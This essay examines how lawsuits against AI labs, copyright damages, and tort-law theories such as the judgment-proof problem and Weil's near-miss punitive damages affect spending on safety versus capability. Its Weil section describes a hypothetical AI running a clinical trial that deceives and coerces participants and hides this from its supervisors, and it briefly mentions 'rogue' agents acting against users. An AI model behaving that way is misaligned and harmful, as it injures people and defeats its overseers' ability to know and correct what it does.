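# How large legal liabilities affect AI labs' spending on safety and on capability

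## The lawsuits against frontier AI labs and what they could cost

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. By December 2026, authors, music publishers, newspapers, bereaved families, nine US states and one estranged co-founder had sued OpenAI or Anthropic. The sums at stake range from millions of dollars to hundreds of billions, though the highest figure is theoretical and comes from a single case.

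It is unclear how a claim of that size affects a lab. Managers who expect to pay for the next injury may take more care to prevent it. They may also write less down, since plaintiffs can use the company's own documents as evidence, or pursue revenue harder because they have a bill to pay. A company can do all of these in the same year. The practical question is how the lab divides its money and staff between safety and capability work. Safety work is spending and staff time meant to reduce harm from models by protecting users, preventing misuse, and keeping models under human control. Capability work is spending and staff time meant to make models more capable or to sell more of them. The two overlap, since a model that follows instructions more reliably is both safer and easier to sell.

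### The legal theories

Most of the claims rest on a few American legal doctrines, which differ in how much it helps a lab to have been careful.

A lab's safety work counts most in a negligence claim. The claimant must show that the lab owed a duty of care, did less than a reasonable company would have done, and caused the harm as a result. A lab that tested its model properly and fixed the problems it found has a defence. A product liability claim depends instead on whether the product's design was defective or its warnings were inadequate. Under strict product liability, the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. Lawyers still dispute whether a chatbot counts as a product for this purpose.

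Copyright owners can receive statutory damages without proving any loss. US law sets a range for each work infringed, and the jury picks a sum within it. The law firm Ropes & Gray gives the ordinary range as $750 to $30,000 per work. The maximum rises to $150,000 for wilful infringement, and a court may award as little as $200 if the infringer was innocent.

US state attorneys general sue under consumer-protection statutes, which forbid deceptive or unfair business practices. They generally do not have to prove that each violation injured someone. A misleading statement about a product can be enough, and each violation usually adds a separate penalty.

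A company that acted maliciously or recklessly can owe punitive damages on top of compensation, so its liability can depend heavily on what its managers knew. Plaintiffs can learn this through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant internal documents. Obsolete's *Anthropic Faces Potentially “Business-Ending” Copyright Lawsuit* recounts two internal messages that surfaced in the book-piracy litigation against Anthropic. When one of the company's co-founders found a mirror of Z-Library, a pirate book site that the FBI had shut down, he messaged colleagues "just in time", and one of them replied "zlibrary my beloved".

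### The main claims

| Claimant | Defendant | Theory | Amount | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book authors (*Bartz v. Anthropic*) | Anthropic | Copyright: pirated copies of books | $1.5 billion | Settled; final approval in July 2026 |
| Music publishers, first suit | Anthropic | Copyright: song lyrics | Per-work damages, no fixed total | Both sides seeking judgment without trial; hearing set for 21 October 2026 |
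| Music publishers, second suit | Anthropic | Copyright: more than 20,000 songs | More than $3 billion | Dismissed in November 2026; publishers may amend |
| News organisations and authors | OpenAI | Copyright: training data | Up to $150,000 per work, number of works open | Pending; trials possible in 2027 |
| Elon Musk | OpenAI | Challenge to its for-profit restructuring | The restructuring itself at stake | Rejected as filed too late, May 2026 |
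| Users and families, more than 50 suits | OpenAI | Injury and wrongful death | No overall figure | Pending; many coordinated in California |
| Florida and eight other states | OpenAI | Consumer protection, children's data | No overall figure | Filed in June and October 2026 |

The lawsuit that has cost an AI lab the most so far is over books that Anthropic downloaded from two pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Kirk Wallace Johnson and Charles Graeber, sued, and their lawyers announced a $1.5 billion settlement in Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025). The judge who gave final approval set aside roughly $101.5 million for the lawyers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*.

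Anthropic made the first of two $450 million payments on 19 August 2026. The second is due on 25 September 2027 or thirty days after a "qualifying funding event", whichever comes first. These dates come from a court status report summarised in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). If Anthropic's stock-market listing in November counts as such an event, the second payment is due in December 2026.

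The music publishers' two suits against Anthropic are further from a result. PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026) lists an October hearing in the first. The publishers filed the second in January 2026, seeking more than $3 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO*. That figure assumes the maximum of $150,000 for each of 20,000 songs, so it is a ceiling and a poor guide to what a jury would award. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reported that a federal judge dismissed the suit in November but left the publishers free to try again.

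OpenAI's potential copyright liability is harder to estimate. By mid-2025 a New York court had gathered twelve suits by authors and news organisations, including *The New York Times*, against OpenAI and Microsoft before Judge Sidney Stein. Tamlin Bason, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, noted in City AM's *OpenAI could face more hurdles for IPO than Anthropic* that OpenAI had no ruling affirming its right to train on copyrighted text without permission. He expected arguments over summary judgment, a decision without trial, to last until October 2026 and trials to continue into 2027. For investors, he was more concerned that nobody could estimate the cost of the claims than that the claims would succeed.

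The injury suits have no headline figure either. *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026) reports more than 50 cases alleging that ChatGPT led to psychological harm, physical injury or death. Survivors of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed thirty of them together. Four more private suits followed on 14 October 2026, the same day the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed theirs.

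*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reviews those October complaints. The eight states filed separately, but they share outside counsel and their complaints contain long identical passages. Since Florida sued in June, nine state courts will consider much the same case. The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. They also allege that it collected and used children's data without proper consent. They borrowed much of this from the claims that Meta settled in August.

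They also raise the issue of "rogue" agents, meaning AI systems that commit computer crimes or act against their user's intention, and Iowa added a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Little else in the table concerns keeping models under human control. Most of the litigation is about books, songs, data and the people who talk to chatbots, so even if it leads labs to do more safety work, not much of that work may be on human control.

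Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued over its conversion to a for-profit business. For more than two years, his suit threatened to undo that restructuring and block a stock-market listing. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Faces IPO Challenges Even After Court Victory Over Musk* (2026) reports that OpenAI immediately began preparing a filing after the suit was dismissed. A claim can apparently hinder a lab's access to money for years even if the lab never pays damages.

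### Why observers called *Bartz* "business-ending"

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in the authors' case against Anthropic that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, the copyright exception for certain unlicensed uses, but that downloading pirated copies was not. He left a jury to decide how much Anthropic owed for the downloads. In July he certified a class action, which expanded the case from three authors to nearly every US author whose books Anthropic had pirated.

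The potential damages were the number of works multiplied by the award per work. The possible totals below assume the roughly 500,000 works that the settlement eventually covered.

| Award per work | What it represents | Total for 500,000 works |
|---|---|---|
| $750 | Ordinary statutory minimum | $375 million |
| $3,000 | The settlement | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 | Maximum without wilfulness | $15 billion |
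| $150,000 | Maximum for wilful infringement | $75 billion |

The maximum award per work is 200 times the ordinary minimum, and a jury could have chosen any amount in between. Before the settlement, nobody knew how many works would count, either. Obsolete started from five to seven million downloaded books, but many were not in English or lacked the US copyright registration that statutory damages require. If two million qualified, the minimum total would have been $1.5 billion. If five million did, the maximum would have been $750 billion, which is the source of claims that damages could reach hundreds of billions.

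Ed Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, wrote that Anthropic faced at least the potential for "business-ending liability". Given the company's finances in mid-2025, that was a fair description. Anthropic had raised a total of $17.2 billion, much of it as cloud-computing credits, and investors had valued it at $61.5 billion in March 2025. An award of $15 billion would have consumed most of the money it had raised, and one of $75 billion would have exceeded its valuation.

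Appealing would have been expensive too. To delay payment during an appeal, a losing defendant normally has to post a bond for the full judgment, usually backed by collateral of equal value, and pay a premium of 1 to 2 per cent a year. On a $15 billion judgment, the premium would be $150 million to $300 million a year, and finding $15 billion of collateral would have been harder than paying it. Anthropic's best legal argument was better suited to a higher court, which it could normally reach only after a trial.

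The risk of ruinous damages may have been overstated. Judges often cut huge statutory awards, sometimes by orders of magnitude, and rarely push a large company into bankruptcy. The previous record verdict, $1 billion against the internet provider Cox Communications in 2019, was overturned on appeal. Anthropic's lawyers also had a motive to sound alarmed when they warned of "business-threatening" damages, because they were asking the judge to pause the case.

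Even a small chance of the worst outcome could justify a $1.5 billion settlement, though. Suppose, unrealistically, that a trial over 500,000 works could end only in an award of $375 million or $75 billion. Settling would then cost less on average than going to trial if the chance of the higher award were above about 1.5 per cent. This calculation leaves out the chance of winning on appeal, which favours fighting, and the legal fees, the bond and the years of uncertainty, which favour settling.

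### The claims against the labs' means

By November 2026, the $1.5 billion *Bartz* settlement was a modest expense for Anthropic, equal to about eight days of revenue at its third-quarter rate. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the company's amended prospectus that it took in $16.96 billion that quarter, up from $1.38 billion a year earlier.

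Anthropic still ran an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, which it attributed mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Its net loss for the first nine months was much larger, at $104 billion, but that includes a $94 billion accounting adjustment related to financing agreements, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Because of that adjustment, the net loss is a poor measure of Anthropic's ability to pay a judgment.

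Anthropic's cash is the better guide to whether it could survive a large liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the October prospectus as showing $131 billion on hand out of $141 billion raised. The November share sale raised a further $81.3 billion, a record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The sale price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Even the $75 billion worst case would now take a little over a third of the combined cash, a severe loss that Anthropic would probably survive.

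Much of that cash is already committed, however. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $69.8 billion of this falls due within twelve months of 30 September 2026, which is close to the worst-case liability in *Bartz*. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) notes that about $213.8 billion of the total is in contracts that carry termination rights or depend on conditions not yet met, so the firm obligation is less than $895.4 billion.

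Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic must pay for much of its compute however little its customers use, while many of those customers can leave with limited or no notice. As a result, the company says in its prospectus, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". A lab with such contracts has to pursue revenue whether or not anyone is suing it, which makes the effect of lawsuits hard to isolate.

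OpenAI is in a weaker position, though its figures warrant more caution because it has no public prospectus and they come from investor briefings and leaks. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) puts the operating loss for the same quarter at $10.9 billion, while the *Financial Times* put it at $13.5 billion, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). On either estimate, OpenAI spent more than two dollars for each dollar of revenue that quarter.

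People familiar with OpenAI's finances expect it to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Investors have to supply that money. In February, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. The round closed in March at $122 billion. BriefTea's *OpenAI projects $278 billion in spending by 2030* relays a projection that the money will run out by 2028.

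OpenAI's planned spending on computing has grown from $600 billion, the target it gave investors in February, to $856 billion in a July presentation (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). The $856 billion is a projection, so it is not directly comparable with Anthropic's signed contracts.

A settlement the size of *Bartz* would equal about twelve days of OpenAI's 2026 cash burn. A $75 billion judgment would equal more than half of its March funding round, and OpenAI would have to raise the money from investors it already depends on to cover its losses.

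Uncertainty about what a lab will owe may harm it more than the likely payment. Bason argued, in discussing stock-market listings, that a settlement turns an open-ended risk into a defined cost that investors can price. Anthropic had mostly done this by the time it listed, although it still warned in its prospectus that courts have not authoritatively settled how copyright applies to model training (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data*). OpenAI still faces open-ended risk from claims by authors, newspapers, injured users and nine states.

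### Past conduct and future conduct

A lab's response to a claim depends on both the size of the claim and whether the lab can still reduce what it may owe. New precautions can reduce liability for future conduct, which a firm will owe only if it causes harm from now on, but they do not reduce what it may owe for past conduct, which acts like a debt.

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* quotes Deven Desai, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who said after the *Bartz* settlement that books cost about $20 each and that Anthropic "should've just bought them". Half a million books at that price would have cost $10 million. A lab that had foreseen a charge of $3,000 per pirated copy would readily have bought the books, which is how liability for future conduct is supposed to work.

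From 2024, Anthropic spent millions of dollars on print books, often second-hand, which it cut apart, scanned and pulped. Judge Alsup approved of this practice. But the company had already downloaded pirated copies, and under his reasoning each download was a violation even if Anthropic later bought the same title. The purchases made its later training lawful but did not reduce its liability for the earlier downloads.

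Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over its acquisition and use of the listed books before 25 August 2025. The settlement doesn't cover later conduct, books outside the list, or anything its models write. Anthropic's reasons to behave well afterwards are at least as strong as before, because the law firm Ropes & Gray expects claimants against other labs to treat $3,000 per work as a starting point for negotiation.

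Suppose a lab owes $1.5 billion for something it did two years ago, and its engineers propose a $10 million filter that would cut expected payouts for future injuries from $50 million to $20 million. The filter would save $30 million in expected payouts, so it is worth buying whether the old debt is zero, $1.5 billion or $5 billion. In theory, then, liability for past conduct should not affect the decision unless the debt leaves the lab too short of cash to pay for the filter or changes what its owners stand to gain from a gamble.

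Lawsuits usually combine liability that a lab can reduce by taking precautions with liability that it can't. Musk's suit was almost entirely the second kind, since no filter, test or warning could have reduced what he was asking for. The injury suits against OpenAI seek compensation for past harm, but ChatGPT is still on the market, and each claim helps OpenAI estimate what the next injury may cost. The states' suits accuse OpenAI of describing its products as safer than they were. A company can reduce that kind of liability by making the product safer or by promising less about it, so which kind this is depends on whether promising less counts as a precaution.

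## When the threat of damages makes a company spend on safety

A company that will have to pay for the harm it causes has a financial reason to prevent it. This is the usual argument for liability as a safety measure, and it applies only to liability for future conduct. Economists have a short model of the argument, in which it fails for harms larger than the company could ever pay for.

### The standard model

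Call the amount a company spends on precautions x, the chance that it causes an accident p(x), and the damages it would then owe h. The chance of an accident falls as spending rises, but each extra dollar buys a smaller reduction than the one before. The company wants to make its total expected cost as small as possible:

x + p(x)h

A company that would owe damages h for an accident minimizes its expected costs by spending on precautions until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar in expected damages. At that point, −p′(x)h = 1, where x is its spending on precautions and p′(x) is the change in the chance of an accident per extra dollar. If h equals the whole harm to the victims, this level of spending also minimizes the combined costs of the company and its victims. Nobody has to tell the company which precautions to take, which helps when developers understand a technology better than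 regulators do.

Under the model, some accidents aren't worth preventing. A company is right not to spend $1 million to avoid $400,000 of expected harm, provided it pays the victims when the harm occurs.

### Harms larger than the company can pay for

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that a company is indifferent to damages beyond what it can pay. Someone with $30,000, for example, treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because either would take everything. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court could award.

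When the possible harm h is larger than the company's assets A, the company's expected cost becomes x + p(x)A, and it spends on precaution until −p′(x)A = 1. Each dollar of precaution now saves the company less, so it spends less. It takes less care the further its assets fall below the possible harm, and Shavell proved that a company with few enough assets takes none.

Suppose a lab could spend $2 billion to cut the chance of causing $1 trillion of harm from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The precaution would prevent $5 billion of expected harm, so a lab that could pay $1 trillion in damages would buy it. A lab with $100 billion could lose at most that amount, so the precaution would save it only half a per cent of $100 billion, or $0.5 billion. It would not spend the $2 billion, and everyone else would be left with the higher risk.

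That calculation assumes strict liability. Under a negligence rule, if a court would treat this precaution as proper care, buying it removes all of the lab's liability instead of half.

| What the lab could pay | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0.5 billion | $1 billion |
| $200 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| $400 billion | $2 billion | $4 billion |
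| $1 trillion | $5 billion | $10 billion |

The $2 billion precaution pays for itself once the company has about $400 billion in assets under strict liability, or about $200 billion under negligence. Shavell concluded that the judgment-proof problem is less severe under negligence because this threshold is lower. But the advantage depends on courts knowing which precautions to require, and they have no settled standard of care for preventing a trillion-dollar AI accident.

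The result also depends on what counts as an asset. Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation is many times its cash, and shareholders would lose all of it if an accident destroyed the company. By this measure, the precaution saves them $7.5 billion, so they should want it. But most of the valuation is an estimate of future profits. Claimants could collect little of it after a catastrophe, and it might disappear without any lawsuit if customers left or a government closed the company. Shareholders' fear of losing it may well encourage care, but liability would be only part of the reason.

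### When care costs money the company would lose anyway

Shavell treated care as effort, like a driver's attention, which doesn't reduce what the driver can pay in damages afterwards. A lab's spending on safety goes largely to salaries and computing time, so it leaves fewer assets to pay damages. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, showed that a company in this position may take too little care or too much.

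Miceli and Segerson (2002) point out in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* that a dollar a company spends on precautions is a dollar that claimants cannot take later. If a ruinous accident has probability p, the company would have lost that dollar anyway with probability p. Spending it therefore costs the company only 1 − p dollars in expectation, and the claimants bear the rest. For a company with assets A that spends x on precautions, the total expected cost is x + p(x)(A − x), where p(x) is the probability of the accident at that level of spending.

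Suppose a company has $10 billion and a 60 per cent chance of causing $11 billion of harm. It can lower that chance to 50 per cent with a precaution that costs $1.5 billion, which is more than the $1.1 billion of expected harm it prevents. The company still buys the precaution because doing so lowers its own expected loss from $6 billion to $5.75 billion. The lower figure is the $1.5 billion it spends plus a 50 per cent chance of losing its remaining $8.5 billion.

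The subsidy is large there because ruin is likely. In the trillion-dollar example, the chance of an accident after the precaution is 0.5 per cent, so the subsidy on $2 billion is only $10 million, far too little to change the lab's decision. Beard's refinement may describe a small developer that expects a verdict large enough to bankrupt it. Shavell's simpler result is nearly exact for a rich lab with a small chance of causing an enormous accident.

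### Evidence from pollution and hazardous work

All of this is theory. The frontier labs are too few and too new to litigation to test it on, so the best evidence comes from polluters.

In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US Supreme Court narrowed the circumstances in which a parent company must pay to clean up toxic sites left by an insolvent subsidiary. Some federal appeals courts had previously made parents pay if they controlled the subsidiary or had the power to control it, while others already required that the parent had run the polluting plant itself. The ruling therefore gave parents new protection in some parts of the country and changed little elsewhere.

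Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this change in the law as a natural experiment. Their sample covered 6,953 parent companies, with an average of 2.8 subsidiary plants each. They compared plants in regions where the law had changed with those where it had not, allowing for differences between parent companies and between chemicals. Over the next five years, plants whose parents had gained protection from liability released 5 to 9 per cent more toxic pollution into the ground. They also made 15 to 17 per cent fewer pollution-reducing changes to their production processes. Output and employment barely changed, so the extra pollution came from companies taking less care rather than making more goods.

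The details also fit the judgment-proof model. A parent gains from limited liability only if its subsidiary cannot pay, and the extra pollution came mainly from the less solvent subsidiaries. It also came from parents that were close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities. Investors seem to have understood the ruling's value, since shares in the most exposed parents returned about 1 percentage point more around the oral arguments than the market's movement would predict.

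The effect is moderate. Companies cut back somewhat on precautions but did not abandon them. Regulators could still punish these plants in other ways, but a lab facing a new kind of hazard may have little besides liability to restrain it.

*Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) examines the opposite change, from negligence to strict liability. Twenty-seven US states held polluters strictly liable for clean-up in 1987, and forty did by 1995. A simple comparison of states is misleading because those with serious spills were more likely to adopt the stricter rule. Once Alberini and Austin modelled that choice, they found that strict liability made spills less severe. The benefit did not appear without that correction, so the result is more fragile than the *Bestfoods* one. They also found signs that companies were moving their riskier work to smaller firms, which had less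 to lose.

In one extreme case, Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone in 1973 to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned and run by two former Allied employees. Kepone dust covered the plant's floor, and both companies illegally discharged the chemical into the James River in Virginia. The Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the firm was worth $32 at the time and never paid. A federal judge did fine Allied separately for its own discharges.

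In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied how common such arrangements were where hazards cause disease long after exposure, as workplace carcinogens do. These hazards lead to very large claims, and a company has years to arrange its affairs before the claims arrive. Using data on small firms that entered the US economy between 1967 and 1980, they linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to the formation of small companies in risky trades. They describe forming these companies as a way to keep assets out of claimants' reach.

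Hansmann and Kraakman, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, report that small-firm formation rose noticeably in the more hazardous industries compared with the general trend. They infer that a very large share of the new firms were formed mainly to avoid liability. The count of new firms doesn't establish this, because Ringleb and Wiggins, who made the count, did not report how many of the firms were independent and how many were subsidiaries of larger companies. Independent firms may have entered for reasons unconnected with lawsuits.

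### How owners can reduce what claimants can collect

The Kepone case shows that a company can partly choose how much of its assets to expose to damages. Hansmann and Kraakman describe several ways to reduce that amount. The owners can put dangerous work in a subsidiary that holds little money. They can finance the company with secured loans, because secured lenders are paid before accident victims in a bankruptcy. Or they can dissolve the company and take the money out. Former shareholders commonly remain liable for only three to five years after a dissolution, and some injuries take longer than that to appear.

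Companies in many countries seem to use subsidiaries to limit their liability. *Managing risk in corporate groups* (Belenzon, Lee and Patacconi, 2023) studied 931,018 corporate groups in sixteen countries and ranked the countries by how readily their courts make a parent company pay a subsidiary's debts. After adjusting for group size and other differences between countries, it found that groups had about 16 per cent fewer subsidiaries under rules as strict as Germany's than under rules as lenient as Britain's. After BP's 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, groups created more new companies in oil and gas than in other industries, especially where the law protected parent companies. These findings are mostly correlations, but some managers have stated the motive openly. Philip Morris's chief executive told analysts that he had formed a holding company to insulate each business from the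 liabilities of the others.

The best-known case of owners taking money out of a company is the Sackler family's at Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid painkiller OxyContin. A Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty in 2007 to a federal charge over its marketing of the drug, and the family could see that more claims might follow. Over the next decade, the family withdrew about $11 billion, roughly three-quarters of the company's assets, according to the Supreme Court's 2024 opinion in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma*. More than $4 billion of that went to taxes. When Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019, it had far less left to pay claimants.

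The withdrawals from Purdue changed its incentives as well as its victims' compensation. The company kept selling OxyContin while the money was being withdrawn, and a later verdict could not take from it what had already left. The Sackler family's own money was not completely safe, however. The family offered up to $6 billion in exchange for protection from further lawsuits, but the Supreme Court ruled that a bankruptcy court could not grant that protection without the claimants' consent. In November 2025, a court approved a replacement settlement of about $7.4 billion, most of it from the family.

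Johnson & Johnson had plenty of money but still tried to use bankruptcy to handle lawsuits from tens of thousands of people who claimed that its talcum powder gave them cancer, which the company denied. In October 2021 it used a Texas law that allows a company to split in two. One company kept the consumer business, and the other, LTL Management, took the talc claims and filed for bankruptcy within days. The bankruptcy would have halted the trials and moved every claim into one negotiation.

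LTL's first bankruptcy failed because Johnson & Johnson had promised it about $61.5 billion in funding to make the split look fair to claimants. A federal appeals court ruled in January 2023 that a company with that much support was not in financial distress and did not belong in bankruptcy. LTL filed again with a smaller guarantee and an offer of $8.9 billion, and a judge dismissed that case in July 2023. In March 2025, a judge in Texas rejected a third attempt, made through another subsidiary, Red River Talc.

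The talc claims were about past conduct, so the bankruptcies affect safety mainly through what other companies learn from them. If the plan had worked, a rich company could have set its own limit on damages after causing harm. The courts have made that harder, but a company that separates its risky business years before anyone sues has a better chance of limiting damages this way.

Some of these methods would be awkward for a frontier lab, because its most valuable asset is often the model that might cause the harm, and a lab that needs new money from investors every year has little to pay out to its owners. But a lab may not need any of these methods. In a bankruptcy, Anthropic's computing suppliers would claim against the same assets as anyone its models had injured, leaving less to pay damages.

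### Doubts that managers respond as the model assumes

The model also requires managers to know roughly how much an accident would cost the company and which precautions would reduce that cost. In *Corporate Behavior and the Social Efficiency of Tort Law*, Siliciano (1987) doubted that managers know this.

He argued that liability must be both inevitable, meaning that a company that causes harm actually pays for it, and predictable. Suppose a design change costs $3 per unit and prevents $4 of accident costs. A company facing the full $4 makes the change, but one that can limit its share to $2 does not. A company that doesn't know whether its share will be $2 or $4 may skip the change, even though it would have paid for itself in hindsight.

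Lawmakers cannot easily write a liability rule that is both clear in advance and hard to evade. A broad rule such as "sell only reasonably safe products" leaves no loopholes, but a company learns what it requires only after a trial. Detailed rules are easier to follow but also easier to evade. Siliciano added that some risks emerge years after a product goes on sale, and that courts change the law in the meantime. Insurance doesn't solve this problem, because the insurer also has to guess what risks will emerge and how courts will treat them.

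Siliciano's main evidence was a 1983 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, of how nine manufacturers responded to product liability. All nine had a reputation for leading their industries on safety. RAND found that the law exposed them to significant risk but gave them only an "indistinct signal" about what to do. Siliciano noted that a company that cannot tell which precautions would protect it may get more for its money by spending on lawyers and on appearing safe.

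Siliciano's only measurements come from a small sample of nine companies in 1983, and the rest of the argument is reasoning. The *Bestfoods* evidence counts against the strongest version of that argument, since companies did adjust their behaviour when a ruling changed who paid. But those companies could estimate what they might owe, because courts had been ordering clean-ups for years, at an average cost of $43 million for the worst sites. An AI lab has much less information for such an estimate; in *Bartz*, the highest possible award per book was 200 times the lowest.

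Liability should therefore work best on similar, recurring harms, such as injuries to chatbot users, where each claim helps a lab estimate the next. Labs also have other reasons to prevent these harms. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) that market forces already complement liability when a product injures the people who buy it. Market forces do much less to protect bystanders from a catastrophe.

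### Weil's proposal to charge for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, accepts that ordinary damages cannot deter the largest harms, because a catastrophe would bankrupt the lab that caused it and a bad enough one might leave no working courts. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes collecting damages earlier. When an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused an uninsurable one, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that didn't happen.

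He imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. A jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. The court awards that $2 billion as punitive damages, or $20 million to each participant. A large lab can pay $2 billion, and if it expects to pay, it has a reason to reduce the risk beforehand.

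In Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the award S for each claimant is

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm too large for anyone to compensate, $2 billion in the example. CP is the claimant's ordinary damages and CT is the total of such damages that could be expected from the lab's conduct, so the first fraction is the claimant's share. The second fraction adjusts for how closely the injury is connected with the catastrophic risk. EP is an elasticity. It equals 1 if precautions that halve the chance of this injury would also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they would cut that risk by only 10 per cent. EA is the average elasticity across all the injuries. A claimant with an elasticity of 1 would therefore receive five times as much as one with an equal injury and an elasticity of 0.2.

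This adjustment is meant to stop labs from preventing the small harms that warn of a dangerous model without making the model safer. For example, a lab might train a model never to misbehave in clinical trials but leave whatever made it deceptive. In a comment under *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil concedes that liability could give companies strong incentives to eliminate such warning shots without doing much about catastrophic risk. For that reason, he thinks the formula must give heavy weight to the elasticity. The adjustment works only if a court can tell a superficial fix from a real one, which even safety researchers find difficult.

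Another problem with CT is that the formula calls for expected harm, but Weil says that in practice a court could simply count the harm the system has done. Suppose the clinical-trial failure had only a one-in-ten chance of happening. A $2 billion award would then cost the lab $200 million on average, a tenth of the risk it created. Dividing by the expected harm of $1 million, instead of the actual $10 million, would raise the award to $20 billion and make the average cost match the risk, but the award would then be 2,000 times the compensation.

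American courts would reject even much smaller punitive awards. Most AI accidents would probably lack the malice or recklessness that punitive damages normally require. Courts are also wary of punitive damages that are a large multiple of compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy constitutional due process. The ratio in Weil's original example is already 200 to 1.

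Weil replies that some precedents support punitive damages at high multiples of compensatory damages, and that state courts or legislatures could drop the requirement of malice. He also argues that punitive damages are meant to make up for compensation that deters too little, as it does here. His reply is good on malice but weaker on the ratio, because a state legislature cannot set aside a constitutional limit.

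Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that courts could estimate the risks consistently. Weil replies that any policy on AI risk depends on such estimates, and that a regulator has to make them earlier, before a failure has revealed the danger. Weil's own rules weaken this reply. Under them, a court should judge the risk by what the lab knew or should have known when it deployed the system, so it should not treat the accident as proof that the danger was greater. Acting after the accident still gives courts a smaller advantage, because the accident can help evaluators choose which dangers to test for.

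Trout's most practical objection, which is close to Siliciano's, is that a lab learns very little from an occasional enormous award about which precaution would have prevented it, and may decide that a strong legal team is the safer investment. Trout proposes instead that labs pay before any accident, through a compulsory government scheme that charges a fee for each large training run. The fee would depend on the risk estimated in a survey of experts, including the labs' own. Labs that had already paid could not escape payment by going bankrupt after an accident, so the scheme avoids the judgment-proof problem. However, labs would want to understate the risk, and Trout acknowledges that the survey method designed to keep them honest needs more testing.

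Weil also wants strict liability, which seems to conflict with Shavell's finding that negligence works better on companies that cannot pay damages in full. But the two are considering different precautions. Shavell assumes that courts know the right level of care and can require it. Weil points out that nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe, so a negligence rule would require labs only to follow established practices and give them no reason to discover better ones. Shavell's reasoning seems stronger for known precautions, such as age checks, and Weil's seems stronger for research whose results nobody can specify in advance.

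Weil's proposal depends on near misses occurring. He accepts that if labs are confident that no near miss will precede a catastrophe, they will never expect to pay the punitive damages and will take too much risk. He thinks there is no strong reason to expect this, but that is a judgment about future AI systems, which studies of polluters cannot settle.

### Why copyright damages do not reward alignment research

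Payments like the *Bartz* settlement do little for alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. In the standard model, damages encourage a company to take a precaution only if the precaution reduces them. A lab can reduce copyright damages by buying books, signing licences, recording where its data came from and deleting pirated files, but not by learning how to detect deception in a model.

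A lab that trained a perfectly trustworthy model on half a million pirated books would owe as much as a lab that trained a dangerous one on the same books. Raising the award from $3,000 a work to $150,000 would make the financial incentive to buy books fifty times larger, but would still create no incentive to do alignment research.

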